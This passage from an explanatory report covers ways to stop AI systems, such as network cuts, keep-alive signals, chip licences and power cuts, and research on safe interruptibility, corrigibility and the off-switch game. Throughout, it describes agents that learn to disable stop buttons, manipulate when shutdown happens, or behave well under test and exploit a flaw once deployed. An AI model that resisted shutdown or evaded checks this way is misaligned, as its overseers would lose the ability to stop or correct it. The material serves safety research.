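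Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the fault. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the disputed report, and could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If those tests are right, the fallback model had the ability that had worried the government. Similarly, if the instructions for the manufacturer's agent give a quantity in the wrong unit, an earlier model will probably order too much steel as well.

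A fallback also has to be ready in advance, so the developer must keep the earlier weights, the software that runs them and enough spare servers to handle the extra requests. If an agent switches to the fallback model halfway through a task, that model may misread the other model's plan, so it is safer to pause the agent, change the model and have a person check the open orders before the agent resumes.

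### Cutting network links

RAND's Vermeer told Hall that if a company controls the servers a model runs on, cutting their network connection may be enough to stop it. A network administrator can do this by adding a rule that blocks traffic to or from particular machines, usually within seconds. The rule might block only the bank's address, or everything except a connection for investigators. If the rule doesn't work, someone can unplug a cable.

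A computer isolated from the network keeps running, which may preserve evidence in its memory of what went wrong. It can also keep doing harm locally, for instance by overwriting its own files or operating connected machinery. A broad network cut blocks other traffic as well, including alarms and the staff's remote access. Staff who plan to revoke a credential or save the logs over that connection should do so before the cut, or keep a separate connection for managing the machine.

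TechTarget warns that if the command to stop an agent travels over a network, a network failure can block it and leave the faulty agent running. It suggests designing the agent's software to switch to a locked or limited mode when the agent loses contact with its control software.

### Controls that act by default

Most of the controls described so far work only if a person or device sends a command and the command arrives. With a keep-alive signal, the system stops when the signal doesn't arrive. In the version Nitzberg described to Hall, each data-centre chip operates only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

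If each permission lasts 60 seconds, the chip runs for at most another 60 seconds after the link fails or the authority stops renewing. The average is 30 seconds if the cut comes at a random moment between renewals. The chip stops without anyone having to find it or send it anything.

The drawback is that a lost signal halts a chip even when it is working properly. If one signal in 100,000 were lost by chance, a chip that needs 1,440 signals a day would halt needlessly about once every 70 days. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would have about 144 needless halts a day, or one every ten minutes. If the chips are training a model together, one halt can hold up all of them.

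Engineers can avoid most of these halts by letting permissions last longer than the interval between renewals. If a permission lasts a little over three minutes and the chip requests a renewal every minute, three requests in a row have to fail before the chip stops. If each request has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 10¹⁵. But failures are rarely independent. A broken cable, for example, blocks every request until somebody repairs it, so the permission has to last longer than any outage the owner wants the chip to run through.

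| How long a permission lasts (illustrative) | Longest a cut-off system runs on | Effect of a two-minute outage | Effect of a two-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | Halts | Halts |
| 10 minutes, renewed every minute | 10 minutes | Keeps running | Halts |
| 1 day, renewed every hour | 1 day | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The harm from the extra running time depends on what the system is doing. Knight Capital's router lost about $10 million a minute, so another ten minutes could have cost about $100 million. An extra day would matter much less for a training run that lasts for months and has no connection to the outside world.

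A keep-alive signal makes a stop faster to carry out, but somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to withhold permission. A server that renews every permission automatically will also renew it for a chip that is doing harm. OpenAI makes stopping the default in the decision too. Its responders must pause an agent after an alarm unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes.

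If only one server can renew permissions, its failure could halt every chip that depends on it. Several servers in different places would reduce that risk, but if any one of them can renew a permission, all of them have to stop renewing it before a chip stops. The halt also has to leave the system in a safe state. A training run can usually resume from its last saved copy, but a purchasing agent may stop between sending an order and recording it. Its software should use the time left on its permission to finish or cancel the current transaction, and accept no new ones.

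A keep-alive signal is therefore best where a needless halt would do little harm and a missed stop could do a lot. For the purchasing agent, it could apply to payments alone. If the signal failed, the agent could still read stock levels and draft orders but could not spend anything, so a false halt would delay a few invoices. Short-lived credentials already achieve much the same, since the agent loses access when nobody renews them.

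### Chips that need a licence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should require an "operating license". According to Axios, a chip would not run without valid authorisation, so withholding the licence would cut off the computing power an AI system needs. If the licence has to be renewed at intervals, it acts as a keep-alive signal for hardware.

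HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an academic proposal to give each AI chip an additional processor holding a cryptographic certificate. The certificate serves as the licence and might need periodic updates from a regulator. In outline, the regulator signs a licence that names the chip and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature and date, and does not work if either is invalid. The owner asks for a new licence before the current one expires. The regulator can decline the request, or revoke a licence early if the chip is online to receive the revocation.

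How fast this acts depends mainly on the length of the licence. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, a chip would stop almost at once. With a 30-day licence, it might run for another month, which would be too slow to stop a runaway trading program but could still be soon enough to halt a long training run. A short licence requires a reliable connection to the regulator, and every outage threatens the owner's business. A sensible compromise might be a long licence for ordinary use and a shorter keep-alive signal controlled by the data centre itself.

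Many phones and servers already contain chips that check a manufacturer's digital signature before they start its software. CNAS says that versions of the technology needed for licensing exist, but that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The existing checks mostly serve a chip's owner or manufacturer, whereas a licensing system would have to enforce a regulator's decision even when the owner disagrees and physically holds the chip. The parts that check the signature, store the licence and keep the time would all have to be trustworthy under those conditions.

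The control would also work only on chips that had it. CNAS suggests that the countries with access to such chips coordinate to build these mechanisms into all cutting-edge AI chips. Chips already in data centres would keep running without a licence, so the control would spread slowly as owners replaced them.

The later *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several controls for data centres, alongside limits on the connections between chips and external measurements that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many smaller jobs need only a few chips. Slowing the connections could therefore halt or hinder a large training run while leaving much of the other work unaffected. It would do little to stop an agent whose model fits on a handful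 of chips. By late 2026, the licensed AI chip was still a proposal, and nobody had shown how often a working version would halt healthy systems.

The main objections are economic and political. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that the mechanisms could impose considerable costs on American chipmakers and make their products less competitive. He also warned that users at home and abroad would worry about the US government shutting down their computing on its own authority. HotHardware warns that a central means of switching off chips would also attract hackers.

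Castro's cost argument is hard to assess without a product. His political argument looks stronger after June 2026, when an American government order ended access to two models worldwide within hours. But that order went to a company that ran the service and required no special chips, so rejecting licensed chips would not remove the worry. Licensed chips would extend that worry from hosted models to computers that foreign companies own and operate themselves.

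### Cutting the power

Cutting the power to a computer stops whatever is running on it, even if the software is malfunctioning. A data centre's operator can usually switch off a single server or rack remotely. An electricity company can disconnect the whole building, although batteries and generators may keep it running.

The cloud company can easily switch off the rented machine that runs the purchasing agent's program. The model is harder to stop this way, because large services commonly spread their work over several sites and redirect requests when one fails. Cutting the power to one data centre might therefore interrupt service for unrelated customers while the agent kept ordering steel, using a model instance at another site. Vermeer considers stopping a system on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

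A power cut also erases working memory, including unsaved work and possibly the best evidence of the fault. The weights and saved files remain on disk, so a system that starts automatically when the power returns could resume what it was doing. An orderly shutdown would first close the agent's accounts, save the logs and disable the automatic restart. If there is no time for that, somebody has to make sure the machine does not restart by itself.

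### Choosing where to stop

Feldgoise and colleagues list what people need to establish before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. This is compatible with the earlier advice to stop a system before diagnosing it, because staff can stop an agent without knowing why it is misbehaving, so long as they know where it is running or what it is using. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion on its own machines this way, although only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

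The right level depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer might restrict their access, and a network operator might block their address. An agent that has escaped from a test environment without its developer noticing may be using machines belonging to several companies. Feldgoise and colleagues think stopping it could require a combination of broader measures and more coordination, and that a serious incident could justify the extra disruption.

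In the steel order case, the manufacturer knows which agent is responsible and owns the nearest controls. It could end the agent's session and immediately revoke its access to payments, in case a background process is still running. If orders kept appearing, the manufacturer could ask the cloud company to disconnect the machine. It would have no reason to ask the developer to withdraw the model from everyone.

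Staff then have to check outside the agent that the stop has worked, by asking the bank whether payments have ceased and the suppliers whether new orders are arriving, because the agent's dashboard may show only that somebody sent the command. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure the response time and confirm that credentials stop working. The steel orders could start on a Saturday night, so a useful drill for the manufacturer would include telephoning the bank and the cloud company outside office hours.

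## Learning systems that do not learn to avoid interruption

Some researchers think that external stop controls are not enough for a system that learns from experience. If stops lower its score during training, the system may learn to make them rarer, for example by avoiding situations in which people tend to step in or by disabling the stop button. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that installing a kill switch is easier than training an agent that does not learn to avoid its use.

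### How reward can teach avoidance

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Researchers in this field call the system an agent, whether or not it contains a language model. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Developers also train language-model agents this way. In examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the steps can be tool calls and the reward can depend on whether the agent completed its task.

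In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain somebody has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one step, going outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The staff wanted it to fetch boxes despite the occasional shutdown, but it learned from their interventions as though they were part of the job.

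A robot that avoids the yard is only less useful. But suppose it could also block the shutdown signal, with 0.2 deducted from its reward for doing so. Going outside would then earn 0.8, more than sorting, so the same learning process would lead it to block the signal. Given enough attempts, the robot could learn this by trial and error without understanding what a shutdown is. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, derives a similar threshold for a small simulated world in which one network supervises another and cuts short its harmful attempts. A learner that can switch off its supervisor does so once the reward for caring about others is small enough compared with the reward for its own task.

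The bias can also favour interruption. If the person who carries the robot inside always puts it down beside an easy pile of boxes, the robot may learn to get itself interrupted.

Deleting the interrupted steps from the training record can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose staff interrupt the robot only when it arrives at the loading dock. If they delete those steps, the record contains no arrivals at the dock, and the robot learns that it cannot get there.

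### Interruption as a temporary policy

Orseau and Armstrong keep the interrupted steps in the record but treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another, such as "stand still" or "back away from the edge". The record then looks as though the agent had chosen the action itself.

The scheme has three parts. The function I gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and equals 1 when, for example, an operator has sent the stop signal. The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, chooses the actions while the interruption lasts. The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys when I equals 1. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the chance that it takes action a is

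θ × I × πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a).

When θ is 0.9, pressing the button makes the agent follow the interruption policy 90% of the time and carry on as usual the other 10%.

The aim is for the agent to act as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, explained this aim in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) and presented it as one part of corrigibility, the broader idea that a system should help people to correct it.

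At each time t, the formal definition compares the reward that the best possible policy would collect from the interrupted agent's current situation with the reward that the agent's own policy would collect from there, assuming no more interruptions. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and πᴵᴺᵀ, some schedule of θ rising towards 1 makes the gap between these two rewards shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero, which allows lapses if they become rare enough.

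The definition rules out a lasting bias from interruptions, but not damage done while the agent is learning. Because the comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, a robot that wrecked half the stock while learning can still meet the definition if it goes on to do as well as possible with the other half.

### How often to interrupt and how often to explore

θ is sometimes set below 1, even though this lets the robot sometimes ignore the button, because the robot has to try things to learn about them. If it always halts a metre before the ramp, it never finds out what lies beyond.

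Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that leave enough room for learning. On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores, meaning that it picks an action at random, with probability c/√n. It obeys an interruption with probability θ = 1 − c′/√n. Both c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. If there are m actions, the chance of trying a particular one on that visit is at least

(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn).

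The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the probabilities of exploring and of disobeying an interruption each shrank as fast as 1/n, their product would shrink as 1/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the agent might stop trying some actions before learning their value.

With c′ equal to 1, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring an interruption on its hundredth visit to a state and a one-in-a-hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes it ignore fewer interruptions from the start but slows its learning. Either way, the schedule conflicts with ISO's rule that an emergency stop must work at any time, so a robot that trains near people would need a separate cut-off.

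Exploration causes another difficulty, because an agent that tries every available action will sometimes disable the button by accident if it can. The button therefore has to be physically out of the agent's reach, so this approach and outside control depend on each other.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning updates the entry like this:

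Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′].

Sarsa's rule differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, the action actually taken next)].

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate towards the quantity in square brackets, called the target. Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the best action next, whereas Sarsa's uses the action the agent actually took next, even if an interruption forced it.

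Suppose the best next action is worth 10, the interrupted action is worth 0, and interruptions happen half the time. For simplicity, let r = 0 and γ = 1 (no discounting).

| What happens next | Sarsa's target | Q-learning's target |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes its best action | 10 | 10 |
| An interruption makes it stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 10 |

If both methods start with an estimate of 10 and α is 0.1, a single interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate to 9 and leaves Q-learning's at 10. Over many steps, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5. If a detour disables the button but reduces the reward by 1, the detour is worth 9. Although both agents have had the same interruptions, the Sarsa agent comes to prefer the detour to the direct route at 5, while the Q-learning agent still prefers the direct route at 10. The Q-learning agent has correctly learned that standing still is worth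 0, but its estimate for the direct route does not account for having to stand still in future.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, given suitable schedules and learning rates. Their proof also requires a finite number of states, bounded rewards, and a way to get from any state to any other. The last condition is a serious limitation here because it excludes irreversible actions.

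They proved that Sarsa fails even the weak version, using a tiny environment with two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a place where interruptions happen, and the second gives 0.9 per step with no interruptions. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first route's value falls below 1.75, so Sarsa ends up choosing the second and never recovers the difference.

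Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the target, which uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. In the example, this brings the average target back to 10, apart from a little noise from exploration.

Q-learning becomes indifferent to interruptions only if the record shows the override, so the result can depend on how an engineer logs the robot's actions. Suppose the robot chooses to move, a safety device holds it still, and the log reads "tried to move, stayed put". Q-learning then treats the interruption like a floor that is sometimes sticky and lowers its estimate of the value of moving, just as Sarsa would. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a case like this. A tile on the agent's path has a 50% chance of trapping it, and stepping on a button elsewhere disables the trap. The agent earns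 the most reward by pressing the button.

### What an indifferent learner misses

Ignoring interruptions also has drawbacks. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the Q-learning result to anything that changes an agent's actions between choice and execution, including safety limits and physical damage. They then compared four learning methods in small simulated worlds, including a modified Sarsa that works much like Safe Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy that earns the most reward.

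In a world with an off switch, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, although individual runs of the modified Sarsa wavered. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In another world, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to avoid it. Drunkenness and interruption both replace the agent's chosen action, so a method that ignores interruption also ignores drunkenness. Designers can avoid this by recording drunkenness as part of the world and interruption as an override, but only if they know in advance which changes to the agent's actions are interruptions.

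A third experiment gave the agents a scoring flaw to exploit. Before the real task, a supervisor tested each agent in simulation and aborted the run if it exploited the flaw there. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw every time, and the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found the highest-scoring policy, which was to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task.

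Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's failure because the overseer can see it. That seems right, but the result also shows that such an agent learns nothing from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent were rewarded for hitting a stock target entered in the wrong unit, it would go back to over-ordering steel after every interruption. Safe interruptibility would keep the stop control usable, but the over-ordering would recur until staff corrected the target.

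### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

Orseau and Armstrong gave a counterexample to what some people worry about, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off whatever its training, because a stop reduces its expected reward. They used an idealised agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, that works through a list of every deterministic world a computer program could describe. It acts on the first description that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores with a run of random actions.

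They made two small changes to this agent and proved that the modified version is safely interruptible in the weak sense in all such worlds. The proof shows that uninterrupted runs of exploration keep occurring and grow long enough to expose a wrong description, if that description would lead the agent to act worse than it could. It also shows that exploration becomes so rare that the average loss in performance from it disappears.

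No computer could run this agent, and the proof covers only worlds without chance events. The proof establishes how the agent behaves in the limit, but not how soon it gets close to that behaviour. The agent obeys an interruption at time t with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps it would still ignore about 7% of interruptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists this work among the formal results that people use to argue that shutting down an advanced agent need not be difficult. The proof refutes the claim that intelligence by itself must produce resistance, but it gives much less reason to expect that an agent trained by some other method will accept a stop.

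### Several agents learning together

Agents that learn side by side can also learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore earns more by tailgating, and learns to do it. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now too afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

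Something similar could happen at the manufacturer if staff often halt the purchasing agent but hesitate once a lorry is on its way to collect the goods. A separate agent that earns reward for completed deliveries might learn to book lorries as early as possible, even if nobody had ever interrupted it or taught it anything about stop controls.

Giving each car a safely interruptible learning method would not solve the problem. Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but when several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others are learning, and the group may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore look at single learning steps. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two requirements:

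- The agents go on trying every action in every state, even as the probability θ of obeying an interruption rises towards 1.
- Given the current Q-values, state and action, the chance of each possible update is the same whatever θ is.

Whether agents meet the second requirement depends on what they can observe. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a separate value for each combination of actions. They satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a rule such as Q-learning, whose updates do not depend on how often interruptions occur. Interruptions make some combinations more common but do not change the results of any of them. The drawback is the number of combinations to evaluate, which reaches 100,000 in every state for five agents with ten actions each.

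Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, which takes much less memory, but interruptions can distort what they learn. The proof uses a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose B currently favours 1 but picks at random on 20% of steps, so it plays 0 on 10% of them. When A plays 0, it earns the reward 10% of the time. If someone interrupts B on 90% of steps and makes it play 1, A's choice of 0 earns the reward only 1% of the time. Because A's values do not account for B's actions, A learns that 0 has become a worse choice.

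El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that independent learners can pass if every agent receives a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the step if one was. The same kind of deletion misled the warehouse robot about the loading dock. It is safe here because, in their model, the chance of an interruption depends on the situation before the step and not on how the step turns out, so deletion removes good and bad outcomes in equal proportion.

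Such a signal would be easy to provide within one company but harder to provide between a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent, because neither firm has much reason to tell the other each time it halts its own software.

Exploration also becomes slower as the group grows. If each of five agents ignores one interruption in ten, and an operator tries to interrupt all of them at every step, all five are free to explore together on only one step in 100,000. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this is the worst case and real operators would interrupt less. Their proofs apply to agents that store values in tables, and they warn that a neural network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push it into.

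### Training language-model agents

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong left open whether safe interruptibility was easy to achieve for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of going through a table of values. The question matters more now because developers often train language models with such methods. One of them is GRPO, which *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) classes as a policy-gradient method. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

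Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. In three attempts it leaves a stop control alone. Staff halt two of these, which score 0, and the third finishes and scores 1. In the fourth attempt the agent disables the control, finishes and scores 1. This is above the average score of 0.5, so GRPO makes the disabling step more likely. The two halted attempts are below average, so they count against leaving the control alone. Like Sarsa, GRPO learns from what happened, including interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this.

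One possible change is to leave the overridden steps out of the update. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies this to simulated drones trained with another policy-gradient method. The steps when a supervisor had control did not directly affect the drone's policy, but a second network, which estimates future reward, still learned from them. Its estimates therefore included the effect of interruptions, so training could still penalise an earlier choice for leading to one. By Orseau and Armstrong's standard, this is probably only a partial solution.

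Conrad and colleagues instead studied whether a drone flies safely once it gets control back. They found that interruptions disturbed the drone's memory of the surrounding traffic and made later collisions more likely. Telling the network when an override was happening helped, and the best of their three designs cut collisions after an interruption by 74% compared with a standard design. Language models have a similar weakness. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models that do well on fixed problems can do worse when somebody cuts their reasoning short or changes the task partway through. An agent that doesn't resist being paused may therefore still be unsafe to resume.

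Some recent training methods instead have the model learn from interventions. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), if all of a model's ordinary attempts at a task fail, the training software corrects it during a new attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the model trains on it, with a special weighting for the corrected text. This may well produce a more capable agent, but a developer who also wants interruptions not to affect what the agent learns will have to keep corrections and stops separate in the training data.

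There is little direct evidence on whether ordinary training already teaches language models to avoid stops. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). But the models expressed this preference in answers to questionnaires and could have picked up such answers from text written by people, so the results do not show that reward lost through interruptions was the cause. Nobody seems to have proved an equivalent of the Q-learning theorem for current methods of training language models.

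### Stops that the agent can foresee

All these results concern what an agent learns from interruptions during training. They do not cover an agent that works out from other information that a stop is coming and plans around it. The results still apply to the ideal agent, which plans far ahead, but that agent plans as though its chosen actions will always take effect. A language model might work out that a stop is coming, because it was trained on a great deal of text about people switching machines off and may find the time of its own shutdown in a calendar.

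Orseau and Armstrong recognised part of this problem. They gave the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, for instance by not starting a job at 1:55 that it cannot leave half done. An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come would start the job. They thought this problem might need a completely different solution.

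*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes that when someone presses the stop button, the agent should move into a simulation where it keeps earning reward, so that it loses no reward by being stopped. This depends on the agent not noticing the switch, which becomes less likely as agents become more capable.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tell the agent about the shutdown and train it not to care about the timing. The agent repeats a task in which it can choose between a short run and a long one, and the reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. Its score, as a share of the best possible for that length, is multiplied by

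λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current attempt, k is how many lengths are available, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen four long runs in a row gets 0.81 times its score for a fifth long run and about 1.23 times its score for a short one. The agent cannot see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing between the lengths at random and then working as well as it can in the time it has.

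The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* tested this on four language models, after its researchers found that the order of the answer options had partly driven their earlier results. One test question gives the model a 65% chance of an early shutdown and offers it a script that would cut the chance to 25%. The script takes time to run, so the model's work would score two points lower whenever the shutdown came. Using the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent that is neutral about the timing should refuse, because it would do worse work at either shutdown time. The share of answers that accepted a lower score to influence the shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower in models trained to be neutral than in models trained on an ordinary reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points when the benefit of influencing the shutdown was small.

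These are real reductions, and the models remained almost as good at picking the better piece of work for a given run length. But they were choosing between written options in a made-up scenario. Choosing "do not take the action" from a list is easier than leaving a real stop control alone halfway through a task.

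## Systems that reason about being switched off

A system that can plan may resist being stopped even if it has never been stopped before. Safe interruptibility does not cover this case, as Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility*, so designers have to examine the system's goal.

### Why almost any goal might favour staying on

Stuart Russell's usual example is a machine that fetches coffee. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes his argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine will understand that it fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch becomes a subgoal. This doesn't require a survival instinct. Suppose the machine has a 95% chance of bringing the coffee if it keeps running, and a 10% chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% if it leaves the switch alone and 95% if it disables the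 switch.

The same calculation applies whether the goal is to cure a disease or buy steel. Philosophers therefore call self-preservation a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a step that helps with many different final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates, and lists gaining resources, gathering information and keeping options open as other such steps.

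Several researchers have tried to formalise the argument mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues treated shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. An agent that enters it gives up every other option, so the best policy for most goals avoids it. They also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offered no extended argument for this conjecture. It adds that avoiding shutdown threatens humanity as a whole only if the agent regards disempowering everyone as necessary.

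Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár asked what an agent would do in a situation it never met in training. As Thorstad explains, they start with any reward function (a rule that scores each state) under which the agent would shut down in the new situation. They then swap the score for being off with the score of some other new state to which the agent could keep returning. The swapped function fits the training equally well, because neither state occurred there, but under it an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will stay on. If training is equally likely to produce either function, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one half, and it falls with every additional state available for swapping.

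Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two functions are equally likely. He imagines somebody who has never seen an albino snake and finds one unattended. That person could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away. People apply what they have learned about theft and snakes in general to the new case, and there is good evidence that language models generalise too. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop would probably honour many that differ from those in its training.

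Thorstad's reply to Russell's argument is similar. An agent's behaviour depends on all its goals, not just one. Staying on helps an agent fetch the coffee, but it may conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so agents with those goals would have a reason to accept being stopped if that prevented the catastrophe. This reply seems right, though limited. Russell's argument establishes a reason to stay on, but the strength of that reason depends on what else training has put into the agent.

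Experiments since 2025 have found that some language models interfere with being shut down, although clearer instructions removed most or all of this behaviour, according to Thorstad. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues found that newer small models with ordinary training still sometimes chose to influence when they were shut down.

### The button problem

Nate Soares and colleagues treated the worry as a design problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Thorstad, their requirements are that a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as the agent changes. The narrower button problem is to change an agent's existing goal so that the agent lets people press a shutdown button but otherwise behaves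 as before.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button leaves it with no reason to interfere only if the reward equals what it expects to score by staying on. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent expects to score 10 points if it runs until the end of the month. If shutting down on request earns 7, the agent gains by preventing the request, and would give up almost 3 points to do so. If shutting down earns 12, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but a cheap offer of steel the next day might raise the value of staying on to 14, and the reward would then have to rise to match.

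Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, makes the reward follow the value of staying on. Let N be the agent's expected score if nobody presses the button, S its expected score for shutting down properly if somebody does, and p the chance of a press. In one version, a press adds a correction of N − S to the agent's score. The agent then expects

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

The agent's expected value no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering that chance. If N is 14 and S is 7, the correction is 7 and both outcomes are worth 14.

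Removing an agent's incentive to prevent its off button from being pressed does not give it an incentive to allow the press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the finding of Soares and colleagues that, at best, the robot becomes indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The corrigibility requirements demand that an agent repair a broken button, but an indifferent agent has no reason to do so. It would have a reason to remove the button's software if that freed a little memory for its main task.

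Only N is left in the formula, so this agent plans as though it will never be stopped, a flaw it shares with safely interruptible agents.

A subtler problem is that the agent can raise N by influencing when the button is pressed, because N is an average over only the cases in which nobody presses it. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If presses have nothing to do with the deal, N is 5. If the agent can arrange for staff to press the button whenever the deal goes badly, only the cases worth 10 remain in the average, and N rises to 10. An agent built to be indifferent to the button would give up almost 5 points to manipulate it in this way.

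In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sees some promise in Armstrong's approach but notes that Soares and colleagues themselves found several ways the resulting agents fail to be shutdownable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot aims to do what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

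In their game, the robot is considering an action worth u to the person. Only the person knows u. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Acting at once is worth the average of u, written E[u]. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when u is above 0 and stops it when u is below 0, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off, which is worth 0. This holds however confident the robot is, and waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be positive or negative.

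Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large steel order. It estimates an 80% chance that the order is worth +10 to the manufacturer and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because somebody entered the wrong unit.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
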